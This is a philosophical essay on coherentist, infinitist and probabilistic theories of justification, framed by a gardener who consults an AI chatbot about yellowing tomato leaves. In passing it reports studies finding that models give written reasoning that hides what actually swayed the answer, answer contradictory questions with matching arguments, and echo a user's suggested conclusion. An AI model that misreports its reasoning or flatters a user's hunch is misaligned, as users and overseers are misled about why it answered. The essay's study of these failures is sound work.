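Suppose the gardener compares a magnesium shortage with verticillium wilt, a disease in which a soil fungus blocks the plant's water-carrying vessels. A magnesium shortage coheres with four things she accepts: the lower leaves are worst, they are yellow between the veins, rain has been washing out her sandy soil, and she has been using a potassium feed. Wilt also starts in the lower leaves and often yellows them between the veins, so it coheres with the first two. The two diagnoses also conflict, which adds a constraint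 that she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. If every constraint counts equally, choosing magnesium satisfies five and choosing wilt satisfies three, so magnesium is the more coherent choice.

### What a model can add

A coherentist can find much to approve of in the gardener's reasoning that evening. She began with yellow leaves and a half-remembered article, and little to connect them. The reply about chlorophyll connected them, and the point about old leaves explained why the yellowing had started at the bottom of the plant. By BonJour's third and fifth criteria, her beliefs became more coherent. It also doesn't matter that most of her reasons came after her hunch. As Haack (1992) reads BonJour in *Coherentism Discomposed*, what counts is why a person holds a belief now, not how she first came to hold it.

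A coherentist also does not have to decide whether a reply is testimony or more like an instrument reading. The gardener can accept the reply if her other beliefs give her good reason to think that such replies are usually right. The advice about blight supports this belief a little, and so does any agreement between the replies and the biology she remembers from school.

She could have got more out of the model. If she had pasted in three years of garden notes and asked what conflicted with a magnesium shortage, the model could have compared hundreds of entries that she would never reread. She could have asked it to play Lehrer's critic. It could also have connected her diagnosis to soil chemistry and plant disease, subjects on which she has few beliefs of her own.

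Sometimes a connection of this kind reveals evidence that nobody had recognised as evidence. Poston tells of crossing his son's bedroom at night and seeing an odd shadow, which he dismissed. The next day the boy, then about two, said something like "snake", and Poston took it for play. A few days later his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake", which on its own would also have sounded like make-believe. Together, the three events led him to take out all the furniture, and he found a snake. Poston concludes that coherence can make information relevant that would otherwise have seemed irrelevant. C. I. Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether it can create support where there was none. But nobody in Poston's house was looking for a snake when the first two events happened, whereas the gardener had named magnesium before anything else came up.

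### Isolation and rival systems

Coherence is a relation between beliefs, so in principle a system could be highly coherent and have no contact with the world it describes. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. A well-plotted novel is coherent, but nobody takes that as evidence that its events happened. If the gardener had misremembered which leaves were yellow and never checked, the replies would have fitted together just as well.

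The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Suppose that on another evening the gardener asks whether her tomatoes have a fungal disease. The AI explains that verticillium, the fungus that causes wilt, enters through the roots, thrives in cool, wet weather, and can survive for years in soil where tomatoes have grown. She remembers that June was cool as well as wet, and that she has grown tomatoes in the same bed since she moved in. Wilt now coheres with four things she accepts, as magnesium does, and Thagard's count is five for each. If she had talked only about wilt, she would probably have come to believe in it, with as many reasons as she had for magnesium.

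BonJour replied that the competition is between systems that somebody actually holds and that stay coherent for a long time as new observations come in. Most invented systems would soon become incoherent. Verticillium usually leaves brown streaks inside the stem, so if the gardener cut through a stem near the ground, one of her two stories would probably lose much of its coherence. This is a good answer to the worry about countless rivals. But the gardener would be choosing between the two stories by looking inside the stem, and BonJour still had to explain how a coherentist can give observation any special role.

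### Making room for observation

BonJour distinguished the origin of a belief from its justification. When a person looks at a desk and believes, without inferring it from anything, that there is a red book on it, her belief is what BonJour called cognitively spontaneous. She can still justify it by arguing that she has a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book there, that the light is normal, and that beliefs of this kind are usually true in normal light, so there is probably a red book there. Her other beliefs therefore justify the belief, even though the world caused it. BonJour added an Observation Requirement, under which a system of beliefs is a candidate for justification only if it contains laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. If a system meets this requirement and stays coherent over the long run, he argued, the best explanation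 is that it roughly corresponds to reality.

Haack found the requirement ambiguous. It might mean that a person must *believe* that some of her beliefs come from observation. This concerns only her beliefs, so it is compatible with coherentism, but she could meet it without ever having observed anything. Or it might mean that some of her beliefs must *really* come from observation. Justification would then depend on input from the world as well as relations between beliefs, so the theory would no longer be coherentist. Haack notes that BonJour wavers, first claiming that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world" and later dropping the words "at least apparent".

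A transcript of a conversation with a model can contain any number of reported observations that cohere with the rest, even if nobody observed anything. But when the gardener checked the lower leaves, she might have found them green. That was the only time during the evening when the condition of her plants could have counted against the diagnosis. However, wilt or a nitrogen shortage would also have turned the lower leaves yellow.

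In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour conceded that if the only assurance that a system contains spontaneous beliefs comes from within the system, any number of invented systems can contain the same assurance. He had earlier answered that people must actually hold the system, but this relied on a direct awareness of one's own beliefs that a coherentist is not entitled to assume. He gave up thoroughgoing coherentism, though he still expected the right theory to have a large coherentist part.

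Thagard avoids the problem with a principle he calls data priority, which gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this as weak foundationalism, in which experience gives some beliefs a little support and coherence strengthens it. The gardener's belief about the colour of her leaves would have this initial support, but her belief about potassium would not, because she observed only a sentence about it.

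Haack calls her own alternative foundherentism and explains it with a crossword. A solver judges an entry by its clue and by the entries that cross it. The clues correspond to experience, and the crossing entries to a person's other beliefs. Entries can support each other without a vicious circle, and the solver doesn't have to be certain of any entry before starting on the others. In Haack (1997), *Reply to BonJour*, how justified someone is in a belief depends on how well her evidence supports it, how secure her reasons are independently of it, and how much of the relevant evidence she has. The gardener's evidence supports her belief well. Her reasons are unevenly secure, because she remembers the wet June herself but has only a reply to go on about potassium. She also lacks much of the relevant evidence, having considered almost nothing that could distinguish magnesium from rival explanations.

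BonJour objected that Haack simply stipulates what a given experience is evidence for. She replied that people ordinarily describe such evidence by what a normal observer would see in the circumstances, and that this limits what anyone can claim. Normal observers can't tell the sex of a day-old chick by looking, so its appearance gives little support for believing it is female. Likewise, the gardener can see that a leaf is yellow but not that it is short of magnesium.

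BonJour also wondered whether foundherentism differs from weak foundationalism. Haack insists that it does, because recognising a dog across a room already requires beliefs about dogs, so it makes no sense to ask how far the sight of it justifies a person before her other beliefs are considered. The dispute is partly about labels, and on either view the gardener needs both observation and fit. None of the three replies to the isolation objection preserves pure coherentism. BonJour's either fails or relies on something besides beliefs, Thagard's gives observation some initial weight, and Haack offers hers as a replacement for coherentism.

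### Why the fit of one conversation is weak evidence

Even if a pure coherentist could answer all of this, the gardener's diagnosis would gain little from the coherence of her conversation, because everything she believes has to cohere. The conversation covered only half a dozen beliefs, and most of them came up because she had asked about magnesium.

Suppose she knows twenty things that bear on her plants, and twelve of them fit a magnesium shortage but eight do not. If she picked six of the twenty at random, all six would fit in only 924 of the 38,760 possible selections, or about 2.4 per cent, so six out of six would be good evidence that most of what she knows fits. But if a conversation about magnesium draws only on the twelve, six out of six is certain, and she learns nothing about the other eight. One of these might be that the worst plants stand beside a leaking water butt, where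 the soil is always sodden. She has known this for weeks and didn't mention it because nobody asked. It counts against the diagnosis by BonJour's fifth criterion, since waterlogged roots also turn leaves yellow, yet the conversation looks perfectly coherent without it.

The model's training text does not fill the gap. It covers nitrogen, drainage and wilt at length, but a reply contains only a few sentences, and her question influences which ones. The training text did not mention the water butt. BonJour's theory also assumes that people have a roughly correct grasp of what they believe, and he admitted he could not defend this assumption against a determined sceptic. Someone who has talked about one diagnosis all evening may well have a poor grasp of what she knows that counts against it.

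BonJour took long-run coherence to be a sign of truth because he thought truth best explained it. There is further reason for caution with a model, because the coherence of a conversation with it has another good explanation. Each word of a reply depends on the text before it, so the replies tend to fit the question and one another whether they are right or wrong.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) base a broader warning on a similar point in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that a person feels she knows something without having judged it. A search engine returns a list of documents that the user has to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. People commonly treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, much as jurors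 in one mock trial found confident witnesses more credible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem remains even when the answers are correct, because the user has still skipped the evaluation.

They trace it to seven differences between people and models, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. A person, for instance, starts from a world she perceives and can withhold judgement when she notices she is unsure, whereas a model starts from text and must produce some output. They overstate this in places by denying that models reason at all, which is hard to reconcile with models finding proofs that no person had found. But the warning about users doesn't depend on that denial, because the gardener could skip the work of judging just as easily if the model reasoned very well.

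In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning from Quattrociocchi and colleagues but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that it compares a model on its own with a human being who has instruments, records, colleagues and institutions to correct her mistakes. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, yet astronomers learn from it because of how they use and check it. For Cabitza and Colombo, warrant belongs to the whole practice in which people request, interpret, check and use an answer. Marchal and colleagues also set aside what goes on inside a model. They call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input and changes the information available to other people.

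Cabitza and Colombo imagine two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources, and requires her to verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that such additions mostly make answers more persuasive. That could happen if the clinician signs without reading, and a hypothetical case can't show how often she would. But if she does read the passages, she can notice if the summary has left something out. A gardener with a similar system might have seen nitrogen, waterlogging and wilt listed beside magnesium in a guide to tomato problems, and remembered the water butt.

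## The infinitist view that reasons never run out

Infinitists think that when someone asks the gardener why she trusts the model about plants, she must answer with a new reason, and that she must always be able to find one. Few philosophers have agreed. Aristotle argued against endless reasons, Hume dismissed the idea in half a sentence, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, the view became a serious competitor only in the early twenty-first century.

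Peter Klein, the view's best-known defender, argues by elimination in *Infinitism* (2011). He rejects circular reasoning because it assumes what it is supposed to support. Stopping at "the model is reliable about plants" is arbitrary unless some feature of that belief makes it a good place to stop. Klein, like BonJour, asks the gardener whether beliefs with that feature are more likely to be true. Answering "no" or "I don't know" puts her belief in jeopardy, while answering "yes" gives a further reason, so she has not stopped giving reasons.

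To show that foundationalists can't avoid the question, Klein invents a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who counts any belief formed on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think beliefs formed on Wednesdays are better than those formed on Fridays. He asks coherentists the same question. Belonging to a coherent system is also a feature a belief can have, and a coherentist who explains why coherent systems tend to be true has given another reason.

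Alston's reply to BonJour seems to work here too, since a belief can be justified even if the believer can't show that it is. Klein accepts that a claim can have good support without anyone having shown this. But he thinks that once the gardener has understood the question, her right to go on believing is in doubt until she answers it. In *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, Klein (2007) also limits infinitism to the knowledge of adults who examine their beliefs and keep only those that deserve it. Dogs, small children and security devices can all detect a human hand, and he is happy to call this knowledge, but infinitism isn't about knowledge of that kind. So Klein and the reliabilists disagree partly about which kind of knowledge to explain.

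### How a reason could add support

If inference only passes justification on, as foundationalists argue, an endless chain of reasons is like an endless line of people each waiting to borrow the same ten pounds from the next. Klein rejects this view of inference. He thinks giving a reason for a belief adds a kind of support that the reason itself may not have yet. The gardener can cite her sandy soil and the wet June, so she is better placed than a neighbour who has the same hunch but no reasons to cite, even if nobody has yet asked her how rain affects magnesium.

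A reviewer of Klein's chapter asked whether a reason could support a belief at all if it came from an unreliable source and the believer had no reason to accept it. Klein answered that the work of finding and citing the reason could add some support, though not enough for knowledge. This is hard to accept, especially now that the gardener could ask a language model for ten reasons why a full moon turns tomatoes yellow, and each would add a little support. Klein's qualification about knowledge makes his position more plausible. He agrees with reliabilists that knowledge needs a belief with the right kind of origin, so giving reasons adds to reliability but can't replace it.

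### Finite minds and available reasons

The oldest objection to infinitism is that people have finite minds and short lives, so nobody can go through an infinite series of reasons. Klein replies by distinguishing between having good reasons for a claim and believing it for those reasons. The claim is justified for the gardener if an endless series of reasons is available to her. Her belief is justified if she has followed the series far enough for the circumstances. Three or four reasons may be enough to decide what to feed a few plants, while a commercial grower with ten hectares of tomatoes would need more. On this view, she can know something even though no question is ever completely settled.

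The reply works only if endless reasons are available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that circumstances never call for more than perhaps ten reasons, which leaves infinitists without a convincing example of an endless series for an ordinary belief. In *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, Podlaskowski and Smith (2014) discuss two of Klein's accounts of availability. On the first, a reason is available to someone who is disposed to become disposed to believe it. On the second, the person must have a credible disposition to cite it. They argue that no finite person has such dispositions for every reason in an infinite series, in the right order.

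A model seems to solve this problem because it can always generate another reply, whereas the gardener runs out of reasons after a few steps. If she asks why rain washes magnesium out of sand, the reply can be that clay and humus hold magnesium ions and that sand has little of either. She can then ask why clay holds them, and why that is so, and always have another answer for Agrippa's sceptic.

However, a sentence on her screen is not a reason for her until she can see how it supports the previous one. Podlaskowski and Smith imagine Carl, who can do any calculation with probabilities but can't grasp certain concepts. Someone gives him an infinite list of reasons and a matching list of probabilities. Carl calculates correctly, but he doesn't understand some of the reasons, so they can't justify his beliefs. After a dozen questions about clay, the gardener would be reading about the quantum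 mechanics of chemical bonds, and unless she had studied it, she would probably not understand those reasons well enough for them to justify her belief either.

Even if the gardener could follow every reply, the model's next reply doesn't exist until she asks for it. Klein says that Dr Watson had justification for many claims he failed to believe because he overlooked evidence that Sherlock Holmes noticed, but that evidence was already in front of him. If everything the gardener could learn by asking counted as available, she would already have justification for most of botany, including the parts she has never thought about.

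Klein also requires that the endless path of reasons exist, whether or not anyone follows it. The model's next reply is poor evidence that the path exists, because a model can reply without a good reason to give. It will make a case for the full moon if she asks. It may also repeat an earlier point in new words, and over a long conversation she might not notice that she had gone in a circle.

### Endless reasons for both sides

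The philosopher John Post showed how to build an endless chain of reasons for any claim. The claim that the plants lack magnesium, for example, follows from this reason: the moon is full, and if the moon is full, the plants lack magnesium. That reason follows from another: it is Tuesday, and if it is Tuesday, then the moon is full and a full moon means that the plants lack magnesium. The chain can continue forever without repeating a reason, and each reason logically guarantees the one before. But the same method gives an equally long chain for the claim that the plants do *not* lack magnesium. If an endless chain were enough for justification, both claims would be justified, and so would every other claim.

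Klein replies that if infinitists say properly what makes a reason available, the two chains will not both be available to the same person, except in paradoxical cases. This reply depends heavily on an account of availability that already has problems. It also conflicts with using a model to supply the missing reasons, since a model can supply them for either claim.

Scott Aikin gives a different answer. His *Meta-epistemology and the varieties of epistemic infinitism* (2008) distinguishes pure from impure versions of infinitism and argues that the impure ones are easier to defend. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemology and the Regress Problem*, his own version requires support from experience as well as an endless series of reasons. On that version, the chain about the moon fails because nothing the gardener has observed connects the moon with magnesium.

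Andrew Cling thinks this kind of answer concedes too much. In *The Problem with Impure Infinitism*, Inusah quotes Cling's view that any such attempt "would undermine the rationale for the regress condition itself". If experience can separate good chains from bad ones, it is unclear why a good chain also has to be endless. Aikin can reply that experience is necessary but never sufficient, because someone can always ask why it should be trusted. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves impure infinitism close to the weaker kinds of foundationalism, since both require the gardener to have looked at her plants and to have something to say about what she saw.

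A model can argue for opposite conclusions without Post's trick. The gardener can ask for the best case for a magnesium shortage and then, in a new conversation, for the best case against it, and both will be readable. Models can also argue both sides without being asked to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that models given pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered "yes" to both, with a coherent argument each time.

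Asking for both cases is still useful if she compares them. The case against magnesium would probably include waterlogged roots, which she could check by looking at the soil around the water butt. She learns little from the fact that a model can argue for a claim, but she learns more if she checks something the argument depends on and finds that it is false.

### Whether the belief depends on the reasons

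Klein accepts that, at least in some cases, a person must hold a belief because of her good reasons, not just have them. Most of the gardener's reasons came after her belief. To test whether the belief now depends on them, she could imagine learning that potassium doesn't hinder magnesium and that her soil isn't sandy. If she would be just as sure of the diagnosis, those reasons were never supporting her belief, however good they were.

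She can ask a similar question about the model, since the reasons in a reply may have little to do with why the model gave that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer.

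Newer models have replaced both of these, and the percentages may be different now. But the gardener gave a similar hint when she named magnesium in her question. If her suggestion produced the diagnosis, the reply could still have explained it entirely in terms of chlorophyll and old leaves. Even if that explanation was a good argument, it could not rule out that the model had simply agreed with her. Asking the model why it chose magnesium would not help much, because the answer would be another explanation of the same kind.

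### A chain of probabilities

The reasons discussed so far have been either good or bad, but most real reasons only make a claim more probable. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that a claim can't be probable unless something else is certain. He thought that if each reason in an endless chain is merely probable, the claim's probability is the product of infinitely many fractions, which is zero. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) show that this argument mistakenly leaves out the possibility that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false.

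Let *a* be the probability of a claim if its reason is true, and *b* its probability if the reason is false. A good reason makes *a* larger than *b*. Write *p*₀ for the probability of the claim and *p*₁ for the probability of its reason. Then:

*p*₀ = *a* *p*₁ + *b*(1 − *p*₁) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*₁

Lewis had only the first part, *a* *p*₁. Now suppose that the reason has a reason of its own, with probability *p*₂, and that *a* and *b* are the same at every link. Then *p*₁ = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*₂, and putting this into the first equation gives:

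*p*₀ = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)²*p*₂

After *n* links, the equation is:

*p*₀ = *b*[1 + (*a* − *b*) + … + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹] + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ*p*ₙ

The probability of the last reason, *p*ₙ, appears only in the final term, multiplied by (*a* − *b*)ⁿ. Since *a* − *b* is less than 1, this term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. The rest of the sum tends to *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the limit is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

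| Links | Probability of the claim if the last reason is true | Probability of the claim if the last reason is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | less than 0.01 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". With ten links, it hardly matters whether the last reason is true. They prove that fading also usually occurs when *a* and *b* vary from link to link. The exceptions are chains whose links come very close to logical guarantees. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the claim is exactly as probable as the last reason, however long the chain is.

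Bertrand Russell made Lewis's mistake independently in 1948 and admitted it when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis did not concede, and challenged Reichenbach to show that an endless series of this kind could end at a value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer the challenge with the example of a line of bacteria. In one version, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not. With a hundred generations between a bacterium and the first ancestor, its probability of having the trait is 0.801 if that ancestor had it and 0.796 if she did not.

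The result offers another answer to the finite-mind objection. A person can stop when further reasons could no longer change the probability by an amount that matters to her. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, she needs 13 links before the last reason changes the probability by less than 0.01. In the bacteria example she would need 90, because the influence of a distant reason fades more slowly when each link is strong.

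Extending a chain of reasons, as a long conversation can, does not always make a claim more probable. In the table, the probability of a claim whose last reason is true falls from 0.90 with one link to 0.67 with twenty. Jeremy Fantl, another infinitist, holds that a longer series of reasons makes a claim better justified, other things being equal. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that a longer chain makes the justification more reliable, in the sense that the probability gets closer to its final value, which may be lower than its starting value.

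### Where the probabilities come from

The final value depends only on *a* and *b*. The odds in favour of the claim are *b* to 1 − *a*, which in the example is 0.2 to 0.1, or two to one. If *b* were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the limit would drop from 0.67 to 0.33, although the reasons would look just as convincing to someone who considered only what follows if they are true.

The gardener's conversation contained almost nothing about *b*. The replies explained how a wet June on sandy soil could leave plants short of magnesium. She never asked how often plants are short of it after a dry June or on heavy soil. If she guesses this number, or accepts a guess from the model, the guess still affects the result no matter how many more reasons she collects.

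Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that the probabilities in their example come from observation and experiment. Biologists can count how many daughters of bacteria with the trait also have it. A fairy tale could describe a magical power that passes from mother to daughter with the same probabilities, but the only evidence for them would be the tale.

In a review of *Fading Foundations*, William Roche points out that this answer takes a good deal of justification for granted. The book explains how existing justification can produce more, but isn't meant to explain where the first justification comes from. Roche intends this as a clarification, not a criticism. In *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, Roche (2018) argues that the mathematical result is compatible with foundationalism, because a foundationalist can say that observation justifies the values of *a* and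 *b*, and that these values then justify the conclusion.

*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* makes a stronger objection, using a version of the bacteria example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02. Anyone who knows that these probabilities hold in every generation can calculate that the youngest bacterium has the trait with probability 2/3. Her belief then rests on one general fact about the bacteria and a short calculation, not on an endless series of reasons. If she instead based her belief about the youngest bacterium on a belief about its mother, that belief on one about its grandmother, and so on, the justification of each belief would still depend on the next being justified, as in the traditional regress. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* likewise argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't address the traditional problem.

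Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply to the suggestion that they have just swapped one basic belief for infinitely many. They argue that a basic belief is a belief that something is the case, while a conditional probability is only about what to expect if something else is the case. One can also question a conditional probability and support it with a further chain. But they say they are not trying to refute the sceptic, and they do not object to a foundationalism in which conditional probabilities carry the evidence from experience. This removes most of their disagreement with Roche. It does not answer the objection in the note, because knowing the value of a probability is not the same as having a belief justified by an endless series of reasons.

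The mathematics is still useful for chains that people can follow. If the gardener has traced her diagnosis back through ten reasons like those in the table, she has little reason to worry about the tenth. The greater concern is that the links may be weaker than they seem, because the effect of a mistake repeated at every link does not fade.

When a model argues both sides, its probabilities can be inconsistent. Suppose one conversation supports a magnesium shortage through links with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, and another argues against it with the same numbers. Each conclusion approaches 0.67, but the probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 1, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. The gardener could not find out which by continuing both conversations. Leaf tests on plants from wet, sandy gardens and from other gardens would give her some real frequencies to compare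 with the numbers.

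## When agreement between two sources makes a claim more probable

The gardener suspected a magnesium shortage, and the model agreed. Their agreement looks like evidence for the diagnosis, apart from the reasons in the replies. Patients ask for a second opinion and newspaper editors for a second source on the same principle. How strong this evidence is depends on how the two sources are connected to the facts and to each other, and we can calculate it with a little probability theory.

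### Lewis's witnesses

C. I. Lewis gave the standard example in 1946. Several witnesses, none of them especially trustworthy, independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But their agreement makes it very probable, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of other stories. Lewis compared a chance match to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large lot.

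Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must not have conferred, since otherwise liars could make their story more probable just by agreeing on it beforehand. And each report must have some credibility of its own, however slight. He was mainly interested in memory. He argued that if seeming to remember an event were no reason at all to think it happened, no amount of agreement between memories would make it credible.

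BonJour, who was still a coherentist in 1985, accepted the first condition and rejected the second. He argued that if the witnesses really are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even when everyone knows they are habitual liars. If he was right that agreement can create support where there was none, coherence might justify a system of beliefs by itself. But if agreement can only amplify support, some beliefs must already have it, which sounds like foundationalism.

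### Why two worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right, on one natural way of stating the two conditions. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related things.

The proof is easiest to follow with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report changes them by a simple rule:

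odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a witness would name Smith as the culprit with probability 0.6 if Smith is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent. The ratio is 3, so the report triples the odds that Smith is guilty.

A source has individual credibility if its report, taken alone, makes the claim more probable. This happens when the source is more likely to give the report if the claim is true than if it is false, so the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is above 1. If the two likelihoods are equal, the ratio is 1 and the report leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

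Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the matter is fixed, one makes the other neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting both is then the product of their separate probabilities, both when the claim is true and when it is false. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too:

ratio for both reports = 1 × 1 = 1

The odds do not change, and each additional such witness multiplies them by 1 again. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) gives an example where this is obviously right. Tim and Tam each toss a coin to decide whether to report that an event happened. Both coins land heads, so both report it, and nobody has learned anything about the event.

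The proof needs a technical notion of independence, because independence here can't mean that one report has no bearing on whether to expect the other. Two thermometers in a greenhouse usually give similar readings, although neither affects the other, because both respond to the temperature. Conditional independence requires that, once the temperature is fixed, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent in another sense and still be no more trustworthy than one.

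Lewis himself required only that the reports be independent if the claim is false, which Olsson thinks is too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that BonJour's claim would be consistent after all under Lewis's definition.

### How a liar can be credible

Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* discusses a case in which the theorem seems to conflict with common sense. Smith is one of ten equally likely suspects, so the initial probability of Smith's guilt is 0.1. Several witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, all name Smith without conferring. If they were all lying, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they named the same person, since each had nine innocent people to choose from.

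Common sense is right about this case, but the witnesses in it have some credibility. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 0.5. If he is innocent, a witness names him only by lying and happening to pick him, which has a probability of about 0.056. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the first witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. A second raises it to 0.9 and a third to 0.99. Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that a witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Such a witness names Smith with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or not, so twenty of them naming him would leave the probability of his guilt at 0.1.

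Roche suggests that BonJour used "no credibility" differently, to mean that the claim has a probability of 0.5 after the report. A report with "negative" credibility would leave it below 0.5. On this reading BonJour was correct. If each witness is 70 per cent likely to be a liar, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.3 after one report, 0.62 after two and 0.86 after three. BonJour and Lewis would then hardly have disagreed, because even these liars' reports make Smith's guilt more probable than it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an unusual definition of credibility and doubts that it is the most charitable interpretation of BonJour.

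How the gardener puts her question also matters. If she asks whether her plants are short of magnesium, there are two possible answers, and a source that is right half the time whichever is true has a ratio of 1. If she instead asks what is wrong with them, there might be six possible causes. A source that is right half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other five, then names magnesium with probability 0.5 if that is the cause and 0.1 if it is not, which gives a ratio of 5. The ratio falls to about 1.7 if magnesium is a popular diagnosis and the source names it 30 per cent of the time when something else is wrong.

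### Whether the theorem refutes coherentism

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* concludes that anyone who grants beliefs some individual credibility has given up a central motivation for coherentism. Roche disagrees. Coherentists hold that only other beliefs can justify a belief, but they can still accept that a belief, taken alone, is sometimes a sign of truth. Roche adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no idea that he has it, and who comes to believe that the President is in New York. Because the power is reliable, Norman's belief makes it more probable that the President is there. A coherentist can accept that and still say the belief is unjustified, since nothing else Norman believes supports it.

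McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, similarly distinguishes whether a belief is justified from how strongly it confirms something else. For example, "all the balls in this bag have even numbers" strongly supports "the next ball will not be a three", and a coherentist can accept this. McGrew adds that the calculations assume the witnesses said what they did. A thorough coherentist would want even that belief to be justified by its place in a system, so the theorem starts from a foundationalist picture.

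Roche and McGrew seem right that the theorem doesn't refute the coherentist definition of justification. But it does sharpen the isolation objection, because agreement between beliefs is a sign of truth only if the beliefs are suitably connected with the facts, and more agreement can't create that connection. It hardly matters to the gardener which theory of justification is correct. If replies to her question are as likely to name magnesium when her plants have plenty of it as when they lack it, their agreement with her isn't evidence that she is right.

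### Two ways round the theorem

In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer (2011) argued that coherentists could reject the assumptions of his proof from fourteen years earlier. The independence assumption was meant to exclude a witness who asks what the other will say and then repeats it. A weaker condition also excludes such a witness. It requires only that, given the first witness's report of the claim, the second is more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false.

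The table gives two sets of numbers that satisfy the weaker condition. In both, the claim starts with a probability of 0.5.

| | Both report it | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, claim true | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First set, claim false | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second set, claim true | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second set, claim false | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

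In the first set, each witness reports the claim half the time whether it is true or not, so neither has any credibility. Yet if both report it, its probability rises to 0.67, as BonJour said it could. It also rises to 0.67 if neither reports it, which implausibly makes two witnesses' failure to mention a crime evidence that it happened. This is unavoidable as long as each witness is equally likely to report the claim whether or not it is true, because anything that raises the chance that both will report it raises the chance that neither will by the same amount.

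Huemer therefore proposed a different definition, under which a witness has no credibility if their report leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness does not report the same thing. The second set satisfies this definition. If only one witness reports the claim, its probability stays at 0.5. If both do, it rises to 0.67, and if neither does, it falls to 0.33.

But suppose someone has heard the first witness and doesn't yet know what the second will say. In the second set, the first witness reports the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so the claim's probability is now 0.6. A critic can say that the first witness is individually credible after all. The probability after one report is an average of what it would be if the second witness agreed and what it would be otherwise, so it must be above 0.5 whenever the first of these is above 0.5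 and the other is exactly 0.5. The critic's reading of a lone report fits the gardener's case better, since she has one reply and has not asked anyone else. Huemer concludes only that probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, which he still finds implausible.

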